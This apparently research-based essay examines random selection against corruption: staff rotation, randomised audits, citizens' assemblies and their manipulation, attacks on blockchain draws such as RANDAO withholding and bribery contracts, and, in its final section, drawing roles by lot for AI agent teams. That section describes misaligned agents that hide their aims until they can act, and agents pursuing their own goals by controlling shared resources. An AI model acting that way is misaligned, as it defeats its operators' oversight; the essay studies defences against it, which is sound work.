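Abbink paired firms and officials at random in each round and compared the results with an earlier experiment in which pairs stayed together. The average bribe offered fell from 2.93 tokens to 1.65. Officials made the harmful decision in 14.3 per cent of rounds, down from 43.3 per cent.

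Later experiments found the same effect on officials but a less consistent one on bribers. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries returned favours less often when they faced strangers. Germans playing firms also offered fewer and smaller bribes. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to returning favours. Rotation did not reduce the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions.

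These experiments isolate the effect of changing partners better than any field study, but they use small stakes and anonymous players. Real officials have reputations, and a broker can ask colleagues which inspectors keep their word. Real rotation is also much slower. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, describes customs services that move staff between offices at regular intervals, which leaves a broker and an official time to get to know each other. Abbink also left out the drawbacks of rotation, such as having to train officials for new posts and losing their experience in the old ones.

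### Random or targeted?

An agency that chooses at random whom to audit will spend much of its time on honest people. Suppose complaints and past offences point to 100 of a city's 1,000 firms, and 40 of those 100 are cheating, as are 45 of the other 900. The agency will visit about 20 cheats if it inspects 50 of the suspects, but about four if it draws 50 firms at random from the whole city.

But if the agency inspects only suspects, the 45 other cheats are safe, and more firms may start cheating once they learn how to stay off the list. Whoever compiles the list can also take bribes to leave firms off it, or use it to harass a rival. The agency also won't learn how common cheating is among the firms it never visits. It can reduce these problems by choosing some of the firms it inspects at random.

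Brazil combined the two methods differently. A lottery picked the municipalities regardless of complaints, but the CGU sent larger teams to those that had attracted many complaints or had recently impeached their mayor. A mayor's enemies could therefore make an audit more thorough by complaining, but they could not cause one.

In 2015, China's central government introduced a policy known as "double random, one public". Agencies randomly draw the firms to inspect from one list and the inspectors from another, then publish the results. They can inspect riskier firms more often. The first draw makes it harder for an inspector to single out a firm and demand a bribe, and the second makes it harder for a firm to get an inspector it has already bribed. Both draws depend on complete lists, since an official can protect a firm by leaving it off the list, just as withholding a declaration from the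 draw protected it in Madagascar.

The policy combines the two draws with publication, so a simple comparison of violations before and after it could not show which part had worked. Reported violations could also fall because inspectors drawn at random knew less about the firms they visited and missed more.

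## Citizens' assemblies: who is drawn and who sets the agenda

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually about 20 to 170, drawn by lot to study a public question and recommend what a government should do. Ireland held assemblies before it legalised same-sex marriage and abortion, France convened one on climate policy in 2019, and Ostbelgien, Belgium's small German-speaking region, has a permanent one. Most assemblies only advise, but some have led to changes in national law, so interest groups have reason to care who sits on them and what they hear.

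### Two draws and a set of quotas

Courts can order people to serve on a jury, but assemblies rely on volunteers. Organisers first invite thousands of people at random. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) reports that typically only 2 to 5 per cent accept. These volunteers report their age, gender, education and sometimes their opinions, and the organisers hold a second draw among them to choose a panel that meets a quota for each characteristic. For example, a panel of 40 might need 19 to 21 women.

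The first draw varies by country. French organisers dial random phone numbers. In Germany, where municipalities keep the population registers, organisers first pick a sample of municipalities and then write to people there. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) gives algorithms for deciding how many people to write to in each municipality.

The second draw can't be a simple lottery because some groups volunteer much more readily than others. *Mini-Public Selection* (Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia, 2023) describes a hypothetical climate assembly of 100 people drawn from 1,000 volunteers. In the population, 18 per cent are "not very concerned" about climate change, but only 5 per cent of the volunteers are. A simple lottery would seat about five of them. To seat 18, the organisers must give each unconcerned volunteer a 36 per cent chance and everyone else a chance of about 9 per cent.

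Quotas can't correct for a characteristic that nobody measures. Suppose 1 per cent of the population belongs to a movement whose members always accept an invitation, while 3 per cent of everyone else accepts. The movement's share of the pool will be

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99\times 0.03}\approx 25\%$$

If a movement's members resemble other people in age, gender and education, quotas on those characteristics will leave them with about a quarter of the seats. Random invitations, however, stop the movement from sending its members to sign up.

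### Making the chances as equal as possible

Older selection software added people to the panel one at a time, choosing at random among those who seemed unlikely to break a quota later. This gave some volunteers almost no chance of being selected. In one British pool of 1,727 volunteers for 110 places, the average chance was 6.4 per cent, but the unluckiest had at most 0.03 per cent.

The 2021 paper by Flanigan and colleagues reverses the order by having the software work out how likely each valid panel should be before drawing one. The software starts with a few panels that meet the quotas and finds the fairest way to divide the probability among them. It then adds another valid panel that would make people's chances of selection fairer and recalculates, repeating this until no further panel would help. LEXIMIN, the version that many organisers now use, makes the lowest individual chance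 as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. In the British pool, it raised the lowest chance to 2.6 per cent.

A small example shows what the quotas allow. Twelve people volunteer for a panel of four. The quotas require two people who are concerned about climate change and two who are not, and also two graduates and two non-graduates. Six volunteers are concerned graduates, and there are two each of concerned non-graduates, unconcerned graduates and unconcerned non-graduates.

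A panel can meet the quotas with one person from each of the four groups, which gives each concerned graduate a one in six chance and everyone else a one in two chance. It can also meet them with two concerned graduates and two unconcerned non-graduates. LEXIMIN would use each kind of panel half the time, giving the two unconcerned non-graduates a three in four chance each and the other ten volunteers one in four. No lottery that meets the quotas can raise the lowest chance above one in four, because every extra seat for a concerned graduate takes seats from the concerned non-graduates and the unconcerned graduates.

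### Lying to get a seat

Unequal chances of selection give volunteers a reason to lie. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a climate panel with eight seats for people who are more concerned about climate change and two for people who are less concerned. Of the 100 volunteers, 96 are more concerned and four are less so. A more concerned volunteer who answers honestly has about an 8 per cent chance of being drawn. If she claims to be less concerned, she is one of five people competing for two seats, and her chance rises to 40 per cent. If she is drawn, she also takes a seat meant for someone with the opposite view. Organisers can check a volunteer's age but not her opinions. No algorithm can remove this incentive while the quotas force unequal chances.

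LEXIMIN can make the temptation much stronger. Suppose the pool in the twelve-person example instead contains 20 concerned graduates, two concerned non-graduates, two unconcerned graduates and no unconcerned non-graduates. The only valid panel consists of the four people who are not concerned graduates. But if one concerned graduate claims to be an unconcerned non-graduate, any panel that includes him also has room for one of the other 19. LEXIMIN gives those 19 as much chance as it can, so it puts the liar on every panel, raising his chance of selection from zero to 100 per cent.

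A group of liars could do more damage. Flanigan and colleagues prove that in the worst case under LEXIMIN, a group can take almost half the panel, with each member taking a seat from people with different characteristics. This assumes that the liars know exactly who else has volunteered. Practitioners have told researchers about people who misreported their characteristics, but most acted alone.

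One remedy is to make the highest chance as low as possible, a rule called Minimax, so that lying gains less. But this often leaves many volunteers with no chance at all. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose a compromise called Goldilocks, which in its basic form minimises

$$\frac{\text{highest chance}}{\text{average chance}}+\frac{\text{average chance}}{\text{lowest chance}}$$

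The first term grows when someone's chance of selection is high enough to be tempting, and the second grows when someone's chance is unfairly low. In most of the real pools tested, Goldilocks came close to the best possible result on both terms at once. The table applies these rules, and a fourth that makes every valid panel equally likely, to the original pool of twelve.

| Rule | Each concerned graduate (6 people) | Each unconcerned non-graduate (2 people) | Each of the others (4 people) |
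|---|---|---|---|
| LEXIMIN | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| Minimax | 17% | 50% | 50% |
| Goldilocks | 19% | 58% | 42% |
| All valid panels equally likely | 20% | 61% | 39% |

### Draws the public can check

Few people can follow these algorithms, so the public may suspect that organisers picked the panel themselves. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers used LEXIMIN to prepare a list of 1,000 valid panels, numbered 000 to 999, with some panels listed more than once. Lottery machines then drew three digits live. Volunteers could look up how many of the 1,000 panels they were on, and someone on 47 of them had a 4.7 per cent chance of being chosen. *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* (Flanigan and colleagues, 2021) gives guarantees for how fair such a list can be.

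A live draw prevents anyone from rigging the last step, but organisers still prepare the list of possible panels, and they could rig that list while giving everyone an equal chance of selection. Suppose an organiser has 30 friends in a pool of 300, and the panel has 30 seats. He could fill 100 of the 1,000 listed panels with his friends and leave them off the rest. Each friend would have a 10 per cent chance of selection, the same as everyone else, but there would also be a 10 per cent chance that the friends took every seat. The friends would together have to meet the quotas, and anyone who could read the full list would notice that they always appeared together.

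*Maximally Random Sortition* (De Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) addresses this by making every valid panel equally likely. Once the organisers have set the quotas, they have no further choice about the probabilities. The result is also as unpredictable as the quotas allow, which makes it harder for a briber to guess who will serve. The calculation is difficult, but the paper's software completed it for 78 of 86 real pools.

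This method is harder to demonstrate in public. A machine that draws from a list of 1,000 panels can produce at most 1,000 results, and the public would have to trust that the software had filled the list at random. De Azevedo and Gölz prove that their method limits the gains from lying as well as any algorithm can, but only under certain assumptions about the pool. In the example with 20 concerned graduates, the liar would still be on 76 of the 77 valid panels.

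### Replacing members who leave

Even a perfect draw determines only who starts on the panel. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) notes that members often drop out on or around the first day, so the panel may no longer meet its quotas. Ireland's 2016–2018 assembly had 99 members and had to replace 53, according to the Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of members*. Each replacement gave someone a new chance to choose a member.

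RED C, a polling company, sent interviewers door to door to recruit the Irish members. The Citizens' Assembly later disclosed that in December 2017 and January 2018, one recruiter had instead found seven replacements through friends and family and contacted them by phone. The seven attended one meeting, on how Ireland holds referendums. The assembly had already finished its work on abortion, so they couldn't have affected its recommendation to relax the constitutional ban. The Pro Life Campaign still said the breach put a "question mark" over holding an abortion referendum, according to the Irish Examiner's *Citizens' Assembly chair rejects criticism of 8th report* (2018).

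RED C audited its recruitment and called the case an isolated incident. The Irish Times' *Seven Citizens' Assembly members not randomly recruited* reports that the assembly's chair, Mary Laffoy, was satisfied it had not affected the assembly's work. Nobody seems to have accused the recruiter of trying to influence a vote, but an interviewer who wanted to pack an assembly could use the same method. Drawing a reserve list at the same time as the panel would remove that opportunity.

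### Who sets the agenda

Assembly members rarely choose their own question. The Irish parliament gave its assembly five topics, ranging from abortion to fixed-term parliaments. In France, the government asked 150 people to propose fair ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions. The organisers of this Citizens' Convention for Climate chose the themes and divided the members into a group for each. Members knew little about climate law at the outset, so they depended on the people who selected the speakers and explained the options. Six legal experts helped turn the members' ideas into draft laws, as *Concilier mini-public délibératif et représentation élue dans l'élaboration de la loi* (2024) explains.

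An organiser who wanted a particular result could therefore leave out an option or choose a one-sided set of experts without tampering with the draw. Giraudet and colleagues, who observed the French convention closely, did not find that this had happened. In *Co-construction in deliberative democracy*, they concluded that the steering bodies had contributed significantly but had not impaired the citizens' role. However, watching the proceedings would not necessarily reveal which experts or options the organisers had rejected beforehand.

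Ostbelgien separates some of these powers. A standing council of former assembly members chooses the topic, and a newly drawn assembly discusses it. *What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics* uses interviews to examine how well the system resists capture by elites. It finds considerable room for manipulation, because the procedures are complex and the media barely cover them, but also finds that separating the powers significantly reduces the threat.

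### Lobbying the government instead

*Les frontières négociées des assemblées citoyennes* (Gaborit, Jeanpierre and Rozencwajg, 2022) describes the boundary between the French convention and the outside world as one that people kept renegotiating. Outsiders tried to gain access to members during their discussions, and some members tried to step outside the limits organisers had set. Organisers had to balance openness against protecting the discussion.

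The heaviest lobbying came after the convention's members had finished their work. In June 2020 they presented 149 proposals, and President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass them on to parliament "unfiltered". The Observatoire des multinationales reports in *Who's after the French Citizens' Climate Convention* that businesses had not taken the convention very seriously until then. Its 2021 report, *La guerre de l'ombre des lobbys industriels contre la convention climat*, describes how the car, airline, agrochemical and advertising industries then worked to weaken the government's bill, which the report calls empty of substance. The organisation campaigns against corporate power, so its verdict on the bill is partisan.

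A later evaluation, *Policy impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025), is more mixed. It found that the government had implemented 20 per cent of the recommendations as written and 51 per cent in modified form. The government responded better to detailed proposals and preferred incentives to regulation. These figures count recommendations without showing how much each would have cut emissions, so a government could score well by adopting the easy ones and weakening the rest. Smith suggests in Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assemblies are real utopias* that the convention's members felt they had failed partly because ambitious laws take years to pass.

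The French convention had more influence than most. A study in Pfeffer's dissertation on climate assemblies, *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making* (2026), concludes that they can lead to more ambitious policy but rarely have. A government can also use an assembly to look responsive while ignoring its advice. The Joint Research Centre warns in *New report examines risks to the governance of deliberative assemblies* that such symbolic exercises discourage people from taking part in future, which would make the pool of volunteers even less representative.

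There are no widely known attempts to bribe an assembly member, but nobody seems to have searched for cases systematically. Even if there have been none, the lottery may not be the reason, because bribing members for an advisory vote gains little when one can lobby the ministers who make the final decision.

### Should drawn citizens make laws?

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero wants to give drawn citizens that final decision. In *Against Elections* (2014), he argues that voters know too little about what their representatives do to hold them to account, which lets powerful interests capture elected legislatures. He would replace the elected legislature with many single-issue legislatures whose members are drawn by lot. Interest groups would have no campaigns to fund and could not choose who served.

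The French case gives Guerrero limited support. Industry had no part in choosing the 150 members, who later proposed measures that powerful companies opposed. But the companies had little reason to lobby people who could only advise. If the members' votes had been binding, lobbyists would have had about nine months to try to influence them, their experts and their organisers. Guerrero's proposal would also end elections, and the prospect of re-election gives some politicians a reason to stay honest.

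The political theorists Cristina Lafont and Nadia Urbinati oppose giving drawn citizens the power to make laws, however well those citizens resist capture. In *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024), they argue that such a system would deprive everyone else of an equal say. People who were not drawn would have to obey laws made by strangers they had not chosen and could not remove. Lafont earlier argued that political decisions need to be justified to the people who must live under them. Assembly members may change their minds after weeks of study, but the rest of the public has not heard the same arguments.

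Ireland used a citizens' assembly but left the final decision to voters. The assembly recommended changing the abortion law, a parliamentary committee examined the proposal, and in May 2018 about two thirds of voters agreed to lift the constitutional ban. An interest group that had captured the assembly would still have needed to persuade parliament and the public. But this protection depends on politicians agreeing to hold a referendum, and the French government never held one on the convention's climate measures.

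Bagg shares Guerrero's worry about elected politicians but thinks a drawn legislature would be easy to manipulate. Lawmaking has no fixed limits, and every decision affects other decisions, so members would need years of training to form independent opinions. In that time they could build careers and alliances like any politician. Shorter terms would leave them dependent on permanent staff, which is Landa and Pevnick's objection. Single-issue legislatures would not solve the problem, because someone would still have to decide how much money or attention each issue deserved.

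The French convention partly fits this argument, because its broad task gave organisers and legal experts a large role even though it covered only climate policy. But neither the French nor the Belgian research shows that organisers took control of the result. The Ostbelgien study also suggests that dividing the organisers' power can reduce the danger of capture, which Bagg considers inherent in any legislature chosen by lot.

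Bagg would instead use citizens drawn by lot to check officials' work. A "citizen oversight jury" would meet for a few days or weeks to answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether officials had favoured a company at the public's expense when they approved its merger. Opposing sides would present the evidence, as in a trial, so jurors would not depend on a single set of experts. Service would be compulsory, which would avoid the skewed pools of volunteers that assemblies use quotas to correct.

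The law would set the standard of proof in advance. For a defence contract, challengers might have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the contractor had manipulated officials. For a merger, they might need to show only that it harmed the public. An outside group could appeal to start a review, or a review could be automatic for any decision above a certain value. Depending on the law, the jury could overturn the decision or send it to judges, experts or legislators for further review.

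No country has tried these juries in the form Bagg describes. Athenian courts and modern trial juries show that people drawn by lot can answer narrow questions after hearing both sides, but a large merger could be worth far more to a briber than an acquittal in an ordinary criminal trial. Bagg worries most that the juries could become one more obstacle to reform. If a company can appeal to a jury whenever a regulator tightens the rules, it can delay the new rules even when no official has done anything wrong.

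## Computer networks that draw committees by lot

A public blockchain is a record of payments that thousands of computers keep jointly, adding new payments in batches called blocks. Users have to agree on one version of the record, because otherwise someone could pay the same dollar to two people, and some users will cheat if they can. The organisers of a citizens' assembly can check that each volunteer is one real person, but a public blockchain has no organisers, and nobody knows who is behind its accounts.

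Some blockchains use a lottery to choose who proposes each block and who votes on it. If every user voted on every block, a large network would be too slow. A small permanent committee would be faster, but a thief would know whom to bribe and whose computers to attack. Chen and Micali (2016), in *Algorand*, called their lottery "cryptographic sortition" and compared it to the random selection of juries.

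### A private draw

In the Algorand blockchain, each user's computer runs the draw privately and gets only its own result, whereas in Athens everyone could watch the draw and see who had won. Gilad, Hemo and colleagues explain the method in *Algorand* (2017).

The draw relies on a verifiable random function. Each user has a secret key and a matching public key. The function combines the secret key with a public input to produce a random-looking number and a proof. A given key and input can produce only one number, so a user can't try again for a better one. Nobody can predict the number without the secret key, but anyone can check it using the public key and the proof.

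Users vote on a block in several steps, each with its own committee. All users share a public random number, the seed. Each user's computer runs the function on the seed and a label for the role, such as "committee, block 500, step 2". If the result is high enough, the user is on that committee and broadcasts a signed vote with the proof. Other users check the proof before counting the vote.

Voting reveals a member's identity, but too late for an attacker to exploit it, because a new draw picks a different committee for the next step. Members keep no secrets except their keys, so any user who has followed the public messages can serve on the next committee if drawn. If the network is working well and the proposer is honest, users agree on a block in four steps.

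The same method picks the proposers. Algorand draws about 26 for each block so that at least one is almost certain to be chosen, and the random numbers decide whose block takes priority. Sending a block takes a few seconds, so a very fast attacker could knock the proposer offline before it finishes.

Critics of Poland's case-assignment software wanted a draw that outsiders could check, and the proofs provide one. But the proofs also let a corrupt member show a briber that he has been drawn. *Formal Modeling and Verification of the Algorand Consensus Protocol in CADP* (2025) concludes that an adversary cannot selectively corrupt committee members because their identities are hidden, but this is true only of members who tell no one they have been drawn until they vote.

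### Two thousand members

Algorand needs honest users to hold more than two thirds of the money. Even then, an unlucky draw could produce a committee with too many dishonest members.

Suppose a committee has $g$ honest members and $b$ dishonest ones. Dishonest members can vote for two rival blocks at once. If the honest members are evenly split between the blocks, each block gets $g/2+b$ votes. The number of votes needed to approve a block, $V$, must therefore satisfy

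$$\frac{g}{2}+b\le V<g$$

The left side stops both blocks from winning, and the right side lets honest members approve a block without any help.

Gilad and colleagues assume that honest users hold 80 per cent of the money. They set the expected committee size at 2,000 and require just over 1,370 votes to approve a block. An average draw gives 1,600 honest members, who can reach that threshold on their own, and 400 dishonest ones. If the honest members split evenly between two rival blocks and the dishonest ones voted for both, each block would get only 1,200 votes. The chance of a draw uneven enough to leave the honest members short of the threshold, or to let both rival blocks reach it, is about five in a billion. With an expected 200 members and the same proportions, it would be about 6 per cent.

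Gilad and colleagues use a committee of 10,000 for the last step, which makes a block final and has to be safe even if an attacker has temporarily taken control of the network. The committees would have to be much larger if the honest share were close to two thirds, and nobody can measure that share.

### A thousand false names

Opening an account is free, so if every account had an equal chance in the draw, one person could join a network of 1,000 honest users, open 1,000 accounts and control half the pool. Athenian jurors tried something similar when they registered under several letters.

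Algorand prevents people from gaining votes by opening more accounts, because it gives each coin an equal chance of earning a vote. If there are a million coins and the committee has 2,000 votes, each coin has a 0.2 per cent chance. Someone with 500 coins therefore gets one vote on average, whether the coins are in one account or 500.

The drawback of a lottery weighted by money is that, unlike the Athenian lot, it gives people power in proportion to their wealth. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of ways to measure concentration, a third of the money is enough to stall Algorand or Ethereum, another large blockchain. *Decentralization in PoS Blockchain Consensus* (2025) examined several blockchains in which validators put up money for the right to propose and vote on blocks. Depending on the blockchain, the richest 3 to 16 per cent of validators could halt it, and the richest 11 to 41 per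 cent could make it approve conflicting records.

Gilad and colleagues argue that an attacker would need to invest heavily in the currency, which makes an attack less likely. This argument is weaker for pools because they run validators with their customers' money. Lido, the largest pool on Ethereum, had 23.9 per cent of the staked money in September 2025.

### Withholding a number to change the draw

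Ethereum chooses its block proposers with a random number that the proposers help to make. It divides time into 12-second slots, each with one proposer, and groups 32 slots into an epoch, which lasts 6.4 minutes. A proposer's block includes a number determined by the proposer's secret key and the epoch. Ethereum mixes these numbers into a running value called RANDAO and uses its value at the end of each epoch to choose the proposers for the epoch after next.

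A proposer can't choose its number, but it can leave the number out by not publishing its block. Early in the epoch this is pointless, because nobody can predict what later proposers will add. But the last proposer can calculate the result with and without its own number and pick the one it prefers. Someone who controls the last two slots can choose among four results, and someone who controls the last $k$ can choose among $2^k$. Ethereum's proposers have a stake in the result because they are also candidates, unlike the boy who drew the balls in Venice.

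Suppose a pool controls the last slot. It will get six slots in the later epoch if it publishes its block and eight if it withholds it. By withholding, the pool loses one block now and gains two later.

A large pool can also remove someone else's number. Nagy, Tapolcai and colleagues, in *Forking the RANDAO* (2025), describe an attacker who controls the second-last slot of one epoch and the first slot of the next, with an honest proposer in between. The attacker builds its first block in secret, and its own validators vote for that block during two slots. It then reveals the block along with a second one built on top, which skips the honest block. Ethereum gives a punctual new block a bonus worth 40 per cent of a slot's votes. If the attacker has a share $\alpha$ of the money at stake, its version wins when

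$$2\alpha+0.4\ge 1-\alpha$$

which means that it needs at least 20 per cent.

The table shows the share of blocks that an attacker could propose in the long run. The second column comes from Alpturer and Weinberg's *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (2024), and the third from Nagy and colleagues.

| Share of money at stake | Withholding its own blocks | Also removing other people's blocks |
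|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.05% | 5.05% |
| 10% | 10.19% | 10.19% |
| 20% | 20.68% | 20.96% |
| 30% | 31.45% | 32.84% |
| 40% | 42.62% | 47.49% |

*Part 2* of an online guide to Ethereum says that this bias is not a significant problem in practice. The table supports that view for small validators, but an attacker with 40 per cent of the money could propose nearly half the blocks.

Counting blocks can also understate the gain, because some blocks are worth more than others. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) models a large bonus for controlling five blocks in a row, since that control might let a trader manipulate a price. With 35 per cent of the money, an attacker would earn about 14 per cent more than by acting honestly, compared with about 6 per cent more if all blocks were equally valuable. The size of the bonus is only an illustration, and the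 paper notes that consecutive blocks on Ethereum bring little systematic profit today.

An attacker may care about only one valuable slot. *RANDAO target slot attack analysis* estimates that a pool with 28 per cent of the money could raise its chance of winning any given slot from 28 to 65 per cent by manipulating a series of earlier draws.

### Has anyone done it?

Nagy and colleagues found no statistically significant sign of manipulation on Ethereum between September 2022 and October 2024. Lido controlled at least the last slot of an epoch 47,694 times. On 12,883 occasions, it published all its blocks at the end of an epoch even though withholding at least one would have won it more slots.

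Deliberate withholding is hard to prove, because a missing block could be due to a network fault. Only the owner of the missing number knows it, so an outsider can't calculate what the draw would have been with it. The Sofia City Court's missing record caused a similar problem, but on Ethereum an outsider can test whether a pool does unusually well after its blocks go missing. The Lido pool missed a block at the end of each of 80 epochs and won 746 slots in the resulting draws, slightly fewer than the 752 expected by chance. This is evidence against regular withholding, but a test on 80 epochs could easily miss a few deliberate cases.

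Nagy and colleagues also found two cases where Lido displaced another validator's block near the end of an epoch. Each time, Lido won eight slots instead of seven. Blocks sometimes get displaced by accident when the network is slow, so two cases in two years are weak evidence of deliberate manipulation.

Longer epochs would reduce the gain from manipulation. Fines for missing blocks near the end of an epoch would too, but they would also penalise validators that miss blocks by accident. A more thorough remedy is a verifiable delay function, a calculation so slow that nobody can know the result until after the last proposer has had to decide whether to publish a block. Such a function needs specialised hardware and is hard to deploy.

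Algorand's seed has a milder form of the same weakness. The proposer with the highest priority supplies the next seed, but if its block is invalid, users calculate a replacement from the old seed. A dishonest proposer can compare the two seeds and submit an invalid block if it prefers the replacement. Algorand limits the damage by changing the seed it uses for draws only once every several blocks.

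### Attacking proposers whose turn is known

Ethereum publishes validators' duties at least 6.4 minutes in advance. An attacker who knows which computer belongs to the next proposer can flood it with traffic to make the proposer miss its turn, then take the profitable trades in the next block.

Burianová, Perešíni and Homoliak (2025) simulated such attacks in *Secret Leader Election in Ethereum PoS*, and 64 per cent of blocks went missing. They assumed the attacker could link 80 per cent of validators to their internet addresses. In *Deanonymizing Ethereum Validators*, Heimbach, Vonlanthen and colleagues (2024) had located just over 15 per cent, although they used only four computers for three days.

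Burianová and colleagues also tested two ways of hiding each proposer's identity until its turn. Both protected individual proposers well but did little against attacks on large groups of validators at once. One method, Whisk, repeatedly shuffles a list of disguised candidates. The original list is public, so an attacker can concentrate on the candidates on it. The other method runs the whole draw on encrypted data, which is too slow to be practical.

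### Bribes that pay themselves

A briber who pays a stranger, as in Abbink's experiment, may get nothing in return. On a blockchain, the briber can avoid that risk by using a smart contract, a program that holds money and pays it out automatically when someone meets its conditions. The program can check that a validator voted as the briber wanted because validators sign their votes, whereas Athenian jurors hid their ballots.

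Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025), in *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, wrote three such programs for Ethereum. With the first, a briber who controls the next two slots can remove a block that an honest proposer has just published, by paying validators to ignore it and vote for the briber's replacement. In their model, the total cost is less than 0.09 ether, or about $334. The cost is so low because each bribe only has to exceed the tiny reward for an honest vote, and because Ethereum doesn't fine validators for voting this way.

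The low price depends on finding enough willing validators. By their formula, a briber with 20 per cent of the money at stake would need about 42 per cent of the remaining validators to accept. The model assumes these validators will take any bribe larger than the reward they give up. Lido's record suggests big operators don't always do this. Nagy and colleagues estimate that Lido passed up 74,782 slots by not manipulating the draw.

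The second program pays validators to leave the network, which increases the briber's share of those that remain. To raise that share from 23.9 to 33 per cent, enough to threaten to stall Ethereum, a briber would have to pay about 318,000 validators 9.23 ether each, or roughly $13 billion at the September 2025 price. Capturing the network is therefore far more expensive than buying one decision, and in the paper's model the briber would lose money without an outside source of profit.

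The third program auctions influence over the draw. A validator that controls the last slots of an epoch reveals its numbers, and others bid for the combination that suits them. Even a small validator that gets the last slot could sell its influence to a large pool.

A secret draw like Algorand's would not stop a briber from making an open offer to anyone who could prove they were on the committee. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers who expose such deals, and raising the rewards for honest work so that bribes cost more. To counter the vote-buying program, they also propose making each block final almost as soon as it appears, so that the briber would have no time to replace it.

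## AI agents: which roles to assign by lot, and how

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can use tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, to carry out long tasks. In a team, one agent might plan a project while others write and review code. A company that runs such a team launches every agent itself, so it doesn't have to worry about the fake accounts that are a problem on public blockchains. But it can't see directly what each agent is aiming at. A misaligned agent, which pursues goals its operators did not intend, may behave like the others until it gets a chance to act on them.

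An agent has more chances to do harm in some roles than in others. An agent that approves changes can let a harmful one through, and an agent that holds passwords or access keys can act without asking anyone. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) simulated hospitals in which agents shared out resources, and told some of the agents to pursue an aim of their own. These agents succeeded more reliably when one of them controlled the shared resources than when they all worked in ordinary departments.

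If a lottery filled such roles, misaligned agents could not arrange to get them. Nobody seems to have tested a complete system of this kind, though researchers have tested some of its parts on AI agents. The rest of the case is an analogy with human institutions.

### Who makes the draw

*Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and found that they are bad at choosing at random. Asking the agents to choose at random is therefore an unreliable way to hold a draw, though it would be the easiest.

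In one experiment, four agents each decided whether to take part in a task, without communicating. The group's goal was for a third of its members to take part, and it lost points according to the square of the distance from that target. Each agent's prompt could also include an identifier, a long random number that had nothing to do with the task. If each agent had rolled a fair die and taken part on a one or a two, all four would have made the same choice about a fifth of the time:

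$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^4+\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^4\approx 21\%$$

Instead, the models' choices followed hidden rules based on the identifier, although nobody had told them to use it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash mostly took part when the identifier was in the lowest third of possible values. GPT-5.4 mini tended to take part when it was divisible by three.

These rules did little harm when each agent had its own identifier. But when all four agents shared an identifier, they all made the same choice 91 per cent of the time in groups running on Sol and 88 per cent of the time in groups running on Gemini. If the agents had chosen independently, those figures would have been 19 and 22 per cent. The groups lost more points than they would have if no agent had ever taken part. Each agent still took part about a third of the time, so anyone who checked the agents separately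 would have found nothing wrong.

Some common identifiers begin with their creation time, so those created in 2026 all have low values. As a result, more than 90 per cent of the agents that received them took part.

Telling the agents to choose at random and independently of one another helped only partly. Groups of Sol agents with a shared identifier were still unanimous 61 per cent of the time, against an expected 18 per cent, and groups of Gemini agents 69 per cent of the time, against an expected 40 per cent. Mixing models might not help much either, because Sol and two Gemini models gave the same answer to the same identifier more than 90 per cent of the time. However, Ezaki and colleagues did not test mixed groups.

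They also asked four models to send about 1 per cent of customer requests to a human reviewer, chosen at random. Out of 1,008 requests, three of the models picked zero, two and four respectively. The fourth, Sol, picked nine, close to the target, but its choices were predictable. In a second batch of 1,008, it picked 17 of the 18 requests that fitted its hidden rule and none of the other 990. An auditor who only counted Sol's picks would have seen a plausible rate. When the researchers told the models not to use any field of the request, none of them picked any requests.

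The models did far better when an outside program supplied a random number with each request. All four followed the number in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases, although nobody had told them how to use it. Only six of the numbers required a review, so the experiment is weak evidence of how reliably the models would catch rare cases over a longer period.

Ezaki and colleagues used invented requests, had each agent make a single decision, and tested no hostile models. Of the 89 predictions they fixed in advance, 21 failed, so the hidden rules may change with the wording of a prompt. The results still support making draws in trusted code and using, for each draw, a new number that the agents can neither predict nor influence.

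A misaligned agent might ignore a number it was given, so the code should also apply the result by giving only the chosen agent access to the role. The experiments did not test this step. The missing record at the Sofia City Court is a reason to log every draw, including abandoned ones. If the program also publishes a proof of each draw, as Algorand does, outsiders can check the draw.

### Copies of one model

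If each agent has a 30 per cent chance of being misaligned, the committee formula gives a committee of nine a misaligned majority about 9.9 per cent of the time. This assumes that whether one agent is misaligned is independent of whether the others are. But copies of a model share everything it learned in training, so in the extreme case either all nine are misaligned or none are. If there is a 30 per cent chance that training left the model misaligned, the committee then has a misaligned majority 30 per cent of the time. It is no safer than a single agent, even if decisions require seven or nine votes.

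Most teams probably fall between these extremes. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) describes a simple way to model shared mistakes. With probability $\rho$ all the agents fail or succeed together, and otherwise they do so independently. Applied to misalignment, this gives

$$P(\text{misaligned majority})=\rho\times 0.30+(1-\rho)\times P(\text{misaligned majority if independent})$$

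| Chance that all agents are alike ($\rho$) | Committee of 9 | Committee of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| 25% | 14.9% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 19.9% | 16.3% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% |

Enlarging the committee reduces only the second term. If $\rho$ is 50 per cent, no committee drawn from these agents, however large, can get the risk below 15 per cent.

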